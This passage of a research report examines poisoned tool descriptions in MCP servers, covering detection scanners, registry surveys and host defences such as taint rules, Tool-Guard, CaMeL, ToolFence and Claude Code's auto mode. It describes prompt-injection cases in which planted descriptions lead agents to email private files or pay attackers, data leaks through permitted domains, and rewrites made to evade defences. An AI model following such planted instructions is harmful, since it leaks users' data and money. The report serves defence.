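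If 1 in 100 definitions were harmful, about 7% of the definitions this method flagged would be harmful, barely more than the pattern scanner's 6%. But it would find about 96 of every 100 harmful definitions, compared with the scanner's 44.

The method needs the tool's source code, so it doesn't work for a remote server whose operator reveals only the definitions. Even if the operator publishes code, the server may run different code. An attacker could also put misleading comments in the code to influence the summary. Because the method checks whether a tool's description matches its code, a tool that openly describes a harmful function would pass.

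Song and colleagues assumed that the code was honest and only the description was harmful. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, looked for any mismatch between the two, whatever its cause. They call a tool inconsistent if:

**F_claimed ≠ F_actual, or E_actual contains effects that are not in E_claimed**

F is what the tool does for the user, and E is its other effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. One of the paper's examples is a weather tool whose code also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have added these functions to make recommendations, but neither the user nor the model can learn about them from the description.

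DCIChecker collects a tool's main function, the helper functions it uses and any sensitive operations. It then asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 two questions, whether the tool's description and code are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it prompts the model again to decide between them.

The phrasing of the question made a large difference. Asking about consistency found only 47.2% of the mismatches in 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand. Asking about inconsistency found all of them, but 21.2% of the alarms were false. The full method found 97.5%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

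The 97.5% figure is probably too high for the full collection of tools. The sample had equal numbers of flagged and unflagged tools, but the full collection has about eight unflagged tools for every flagged one. The checker missed mismatches in 5 of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatched tools in the full collection and found roughly 83% of the total.

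Ordinary security scanners found far fewer of these mismatches than DCIChecker, mostly because they check for other problems. DCIChecker flagged 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, while the MCP scanner Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21.

Checking tools one at a time also misses risks that arise from combinations. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that blocks dangerous commands and another that writes files. Each seems reasonable alone, but writing files can provide a way around the block. The researchers' scanner looks for chains of tools like this in each server's code. In a sample of 100 servers, it reported 20 chains. The researchers reproduced 19 of them, and in each of the 19, the last tool alone did not have the same effect. The flaws were in ordinary servers with no poisoned definitions, so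 a reviewer could approve every definition and still leave the user exposed.

### How many public definitions are harmful?

Surveys of public servers disagree widely about how common harmful definitions are. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers, or about 104, "exhibit MCP-specific tool poisoning". This figure counts servers flagged by a scanner made for MCP, not proven attacks. A scanner with the 7.2% false alarm rate that Shaikh and Montaruli measured could produce a figure of this size even if every definition were harmless.

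Manual checks gave very different results. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries and searched the tool descriptions in four of them for suspicious phrases and attention-seeking labels. They found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions. Most were demonstrations, including one made deliberately vulnerable for teaching. In five others, the developers had apparently not realised that telling the model to use another tool could lead to wrong calls. One of these five had an email tool that told the model to use a second tool to remove handled messages from the inbox. Li and Gao report no actual attack among the 18.

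Kraishan's census of the official MCP registry found no poisoned definitions. The scanner looked for overt signs, such as instructions to hide an action from the user, in the code of 14,353 servers. With no cases in that sample, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 0.027%. However, the scanner could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories behind those servers. Counting only those repositories raises the limit to about 0.09%. That is still far below 5.5%, a rate at which Kraishan would have expected more than 200 cases.

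The zero applies only to harmful text that the patterns could recognise. Kraishan manually checked samples of the scanner's alarms for seven other kinds of weakness. Overall, 56% were correct, ranging from 17% for command injection to 93% for dependencies without a fixed version. The scanner raised no poisoning alarms to check, so its accuracy on real poisoned definitions is unknown. The surveys also covered different servers at different times. Still, the two that describe individual cases or use narrow rules suggest that openly malicious definitions were rare in public registries.

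Inaccurate definitions are much more common. Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and found 1,907 inconsistent tools (9.93%), with at least one on 35% of the servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description, possibly because some developers didn't know that the Python kit takes descriptions from comments in the code. Of the 17,030 tools the checker could compare, 11.2% were inconsistent, or about 13% after a rough correction for the checker's errors.

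The most common fault, in 35.4% of the inconsistent tools, was a description that promised something the code didn't do. About a quarter of the cases mainly involved undisclosed side effects. The researchers give these examples:

| What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
| User approval before a trade on an exchange | Submits the order without asking |
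| Conversion of a PDF file on the user's computer | Uploads the file to an outside service |
| Repetition of a message | Adds a secret key to the reply |

A careless developer could have made any of these mistakes. The weather tool looks like a copying error, and the PDF description may date from an earlier version of the code. But a confidential document leaves the computer either way, so the harm to users can be the same as in an attack. Comparing the description with the code can reveal the upload, but not whether the developer intended it.

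These findings also make the alarms from Song and colleagues' method harder to interpret, because it classifies every mismatch as an injected instruction, and roughly one real tool in nine has a mismatch, often without any attacker. On public servers, many alarms would therefore be the result of poor documentation. A directory that wants accurate listings could still use them, but showing malice would require more evidence.

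Many accurate descriptions also leave out information that a reviewer would want. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classified the descriptions of 1,856 tools. About 65% stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% included security information. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 servers at random and found that 58.8% of their tools had no safety annotations, compared with 41.5% of tools in a hand-picked collection. Surveys of popular or well-maintained servers may therefore overstate how well tools are documented.

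Surveys of source code and registry entries can also miss what servers send to users. *Exposed by Design* (2026) instead audited 414 live servers on the internet, because servers in production may differ substantially from their registry entries. But a survey of live servers may still miss a targeted attack, because a remote server can send different definitions to different users.

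## What can limit tool use when the model has been misled?

Inspection misses some harmful definitions, so a host also needs protection for the case in which the model has read one and followed it. The risk then has two factors:

**P(harm) = P(model requests a harmful call) × P(host carries out the call, if requested)**

Training and warnings in the system prompt reduce the first factor, but a model that usually complies may still fail. The host controls the second factor, because the model only writes requests and the host carries them out. If the host's email tool refuses every address outside the company, no wording in a tool description can make the tool send a message to an outside address.

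In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of prompting GPT-4o to resist attacks. The first was a system prompt that told the model to focus on each tool's core function and ignore injected messages. It cut the attack success rate of poisoned tool descriptions from 42.3% to 19.6%. In the second, the host repeated the user's request after every tool call. This reminder didn't help. The rate was 39.2% without it and 43.3% with it.

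A strict way to judge a control is to assume that the model always obeys the attacker. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes such a model in its list of attackers. The protection it describes still depends on parts of the system that the host must trust, including the tools' own code and the channel through which the user approves calls. According to *CapLite* (2026), the defences with the strongest guarantees move the decision out of the model's context and into code.

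### What each control can stop

Each of the host's controls still works when a particular assumption about tool definitions turns out to be false.

| Control | Still works even if | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Offering fewer tools | One tool's description affects the use of another | Misuse of the tools that remain |
| Forbidding calls for a turn | The text the model reads contains instructions | A false or misleading answer |
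| Checking argument values | A description redirects a trusted tool | Harm within the permitted values |
| Asking the user | A definition has changed since approval | Calls the user can't see in full or doesn't read |
| Narrow credentials | The server doesn't deserve trust | Misuse of whatever the credentials do allow |
| Sandboxing | A local server's code does more than its description states | Misuse of tools outside the sandbox |
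| Network limits | A short list of tools can still do serious damage | Deleted files, or leaks through a permitted address |

**Offering fewer tools.** In Anthropic's toolsets for operating a browser or a computer, the application can disable individual tools so that Claude doesn't receive their definitions. This makes a call to a disabled tool less likely, but Claude may still write the tool's name, so the application has to block the call by returning an error. When Shi and colleagues automatically filtered out tools that seemed irrelevant to the task, the attack success rate fell from 42.3% to 10.3%, but the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack also fell, from 78.4% to 69.1%.

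A host can forbid tool calls while the model summarises a document from a stranger, so that an instruction in the document can't trigger one. Forcing a particular tool protects much less, because the model still chooses the arguments. In Invariant Labs' email test, the agent called the right tool with the wrong address. Anthropic lets developers list which callers may use a tool, but leaving direct calls off the list only "guides Claude" to call the tool from code, so a host that needs to block direct calls has to do its own check of the caller.

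**Checking arguments.** Strict mode doesn't check whether values are correct, so the host needs its own rules for them, for example that a recipient must appear in the user's request. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) measured the effect of such rules in tests with planted tool results and false memories. With the rest of the ToolFence system in place, attacks on a Llama 3.3 model succeeded 24.0% of the time without the rules for sensitive arguments and 5.1% of the time with them. The rules can't come from the server's own input schema, since a malicious server could change it.

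Narrow credentials limit what a misled model can do. An access token that can only read one code repository can't be used to open another or change anything, regardless of the server's annotations. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. This limits the loss if an attacker steals them.

A sandbox should contain the agent's own file and command tools as well as the servers, because a poisoned description can lead the model to misuse any tool left outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Each new capability needs configuring, and a tool that needs the network or the user's own machine breaks the isolation.

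**Network limits.** In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which restricts the outgoing requests that could carry a ChatGPT user's data to an attacker. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that OpenAI's head of security said the mode was not meant for everyone because it reduces functionality. ChatGPT can still read harmful instructions in this mode, and they can make its answers wrong.

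Lists of permitted addresses often have gaps. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only certain domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API. Security researchers showed that an attacker could make the agent use this API to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Google's Antigravity editor permitted a site where anyone can create an address and record what is sent to it. Both domains were legitimate, so a host has to consider who can receive data at each permitted address as well as who owns the domain.

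None of these controls prevents a remote weather server from storing the locations it receives in ordinary use. The host can only send the server less information, such as a city instead of a street address.

### When each tool is acceptable but the set is not

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft of data, because an attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content to carry instructions to the agent, and a way to get the data out. Many tools meet more than one of these conditions. An email tool reads private messages, some of which come from strangers, and a tool that loads a web address can send data as part of that address.

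Suppose a user's agent has three tools. `read_file` opens documents on the user's computer, `get_weather` returns forecasts from a remote server, and `send_email` sends messages. The user might reasonably approve each one. The user asks the agent to read a travel file, check the weather in New York and email a colleague some packing advice. The file also contains a passport number, and the forecast contains a planted instruction to email the file to someone else.

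The host applies one rule, which is to block sending once the agent has read untrusted content:

**allow a sending call only if U = 0**

U starts at 0 and changes to 1 when untrusted content enters the session. It doesn't change back.

| Call | U before the call | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` opens the travel file | 0 | Runs | Runs |
| `get_weather` fetches the forecast | 0 | Runs | Runs |
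| `send_email` sends the file to the attacker | 1 | Runs | Blocked |
| `send_email` sends the advice to the colleague | 1 | Runs | Blocked |

The rule stops the theft even if the model follows the planted instruction, but it also blocks the email the user wanted. Model Context Protocol quotes a softer version, in which the host may ask the user to approve the call instead of blocking it. The host could also allow the email if the recipient's address appears in the user's request. The passport number might still be in the message, but it would go only to the colleague.

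The example has a gap because `get_weather` also sends data to its operator through the arguments. A misled model could put the passport number in the `location` field of a second weather request. The host should therefore treat every call to a remote server as one that sends data, or accept only known city names as locations.

The second gap is that the rule does not cover tool definitions. The model reads the description of `get_weather` before any call, so if the planted instruction is there, U is wrong from the start, and the rule would allow an email sent before the weather request. To apply the rule consistently, the host has to set U to 1 as soon as it loads a definition that nobody has reviewed. This would block sending for the whole session, so a more practical policy is to load only reviewed and pinned definitions when a session also has private data and a way to send it.

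Willison argues that the ability to send data is usually the easiest of the three to remove, because an agent without private data or outside content is far less useful. A developer who builds an agent for one purpose can also restrict it from the start. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which Willison (2025) discusses, recommends designs that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Such designs suit a company's invoice agent better than a general assistant, whose users choose their own tools.

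### Isolated planning

Blocking a call leaves a poisoned description in the context window, where it can affect the next attempt. Shi and colleagues propose separating the tools so that the description no longer influences the model's decision about the targeted tool. They call this approach isolated planning and their system Tool-Guard.

Suppose a user asks for an account balance, and a poisoned weather description leads the model to propose a payment to the attacker first.

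1. **Start.** All tools are in a list called "Others". A second list, "Influenced", is empty.
2. **Proposal.** The model proposes a call to `send_money`.
3. **Checks.** Before the call runs, a language model answers two questions. The first is whether the tool fits the user's task and the steps so far. The second is whether the arguments come from the user's request or earlier results.
4. **Separation.** The payment fails a check, so the host doesn't run it. It moves `send_money` to the "Influenced" list. The weather tool stays where it was, because the system doesn't need to know which description caused the problem.
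5. **New plan.** The model now plans once with each list. When it sees `send_money`, it no longer sees the weather description and has no reason to make a payment. From the other list, it proposes `get_balance`.
6. **Execution.** The new call passes both checks and runs. If both lists produce a usable call, the system picks one by a fixed rule or at random.

The payment tool remains available, so the agent can still use it if the user really wants to pay someone. A system that removed the tool would lose that ability.

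The researchers tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings. They poisoned about 40% of the tools in each setting, mostly little-used ones, and aimed the attacks at more sensitive tools.

| Model | Attack success rate, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3% → 2.1% | 76.3% → 72.2% |
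| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% → 1.0% | 64.9% → 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% → 1.0% | 69.1% → 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% → 0% | 60.8% → 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1% → 1.0% | 69.1% → 69.1% |

GPT-4o completed four fewer of the 97 tasks. That may be chance, since the share of completed tasks varied by about four percentage points between repeated runs. The slowdown is clearer. With GPT-4o-mini, tasks took about 3.7 times as long and used about 1.45 times as many tokens.

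The checks stop most of the attacks. With the checks alone, GPT-4o's attack success rate was also 2.1%, but it completed only 26.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 58.8% for the full system. Separating the tools mainly helps the agent recover and finish its tasks.

The checks still rely on a model's judgement, and their instructions tell that model to accept a call by default. The system therefore makes a harmful call unlikely but not impossible. In one test, the researchers used automated methods to rewrite the poisoned descriptions to get past the defence, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to at most 2.1%. All five models in the table are old, so it is unknown how much current models would benefit.

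The paper also describes the system inconsistently. In the main text, the model plans separately with each list, and the checks never receive tool descriptions. But the prompts in the appendix put both lists in one planning prompt and give the first check the description of the proposed tool. With both lists in one prompt, the poisoned description could still influence the choice of `send_money`. The main text's version is the better one to build on, because the appendix version doesn't really isolate the tools.

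### CaMeL and the limits of its guarantee

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted data. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

A first model, called the privileged model, reads the request and turns it into a short program, roughly like this:

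```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

The system then handles the request as follows.

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The privileged model never sees the email.
2. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so an instruction in the email can't make it call one.
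3. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. Any value computed from the address inherits these restrictions.
4. Before `send_email` runs, a policy written in code examines the tags. If the address is one the user trusts, the email goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

A planted instruction in the email can't add a step to the program, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The tags are meant to catch this. Willison's earlier design had the two models but no tags, so it would have sent the email.

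The guarantee depends on the program being free of an attacker's influence. To write the program, the privileged model must know which tools exist and what they do, so it has to read tool definitions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's threat model as trusting the system prompt, where hosts often put those definitions. If a poisoned description leads the privileged model to write the attacker's address directly into the program, the tags offer little help, because CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, treats such values as trusted.

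Li and colleagues tested CaMeL against harmful tool results using AgentDojo, and against poisoned definitions using 150 cases from MCPTox, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The results below are for the model Qwen3-max.

| Defence | Attack success rate, harmful results | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate, poisoned definitions | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
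| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 38.1% | 67.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% | 12.3% | 44.4% |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% | 6.1% | 65.4% |

CaMeL stopped every attack through tool results, but about one in eight attacks through definitions still succeeded. This fits the explanation above, although the researchers don't report how those attacks got through. CaMeL reduces the risk from false definitions, but its guarantee covers only harmful tool results.

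With CaMeL, the agent completed about a third fewer tasks, and in a sample of 200 runs the average time rose from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Because CaMeL checks the policies only when a tool is about to run, a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the whole program before it starts, so the privileged model can repair a plan that breaks a rule.

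Li and colleagues' ToolFence deals with false definitions more directly. The agent reads the servers' descriptions as usual, but the host keeps a separate, reviewed list of tools with their arguments and effects. A model given only this list and the user's request writes the permissions for the task, such as one payment of $100 to a named recipient. Ordinary code then compares each call with the permissions. A poisoned description can still lead the agent to propose a different payment, but it can't add a permission for that payment.

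The results come from ToolFence's own developers, and the method has weaknesses. Someone has to review the list. If a task needs a call that the first permissions left out, another model can approve it, and that model can make mistakes. In one test, the user's request already contained the attacker's account number, presented as a new landlord's, so the payment to the attacker matched the permission. Attacks spread over many steps succeeded 29.4% of the time on Qwen3-max.

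### Confirmation in practice

Most hosts use neither of these systems and depend on the user to stop a harmful call. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) compares seven hosts, which it calls MCP clients. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tried four attacks with poisoned descriptions on each host.

| Host | Reading private files | Logging the user's tool use | Creating a deceptive link | Running a remote script |
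|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

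The evidence from Huang and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. They attribute all seven blocks in the file and script tests to the model refusing, so the same hosts might have failed with another model. Cursor's poor result is hard to interpret because it ran several models, while most other hosts ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cursor and Cline also ran the remote script only when explicitly told to. The researchers judged sandboxing from documents and didn't test it.

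Five of the seven hosts in the comparison didn't check tool descriptions before loading them, and the other two checked them only partly. Claude Desktop and Cline listed every argument in their approval windows, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. Invariant Labs had shown the same weakness in Cursor in April 2025.

Even a clear permission window doesn't help if people stop reading it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent Claude Code accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate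 was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off. They do pay attention to some questions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A few questions about important decisions may therefore give more protection than a question before every command.

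Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a second model to decide which calls may run. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so text planted in a result can't influence it directly. The same should be true of a poisoned definition. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans.

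Auto mode is still a probabilistic check. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. Willison accepts that it works better than constantly asking the user for confirmation, but doubts that it could recognise a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as a normal part of testing. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

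These costs help explain why developers of autonomous agents prefer sandboxes to confirmation, while large companies want more labels on tools. An agent that runs for hours can't keep stopping to wait for confirmation. A company that connects many servers to private data can use labels to apply rules in software, such as blocking outside tools after an agent has read private records. Sandboxes and labels can work together, but a sandbox or network limit still applies when a label is false. Model Context Protocol therefore advises developers to use a sandbox or network limit for any guarantee that data can't leave.

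More precise labels could let restrictions block fewer legitimate actions. A working group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies is considering whether to label tool results as well as tools. An email server could then mark a message from a stranger as untrusted and one from the user's own company as trusted, and the host would need to block sending only after the model had read the untrusted message.
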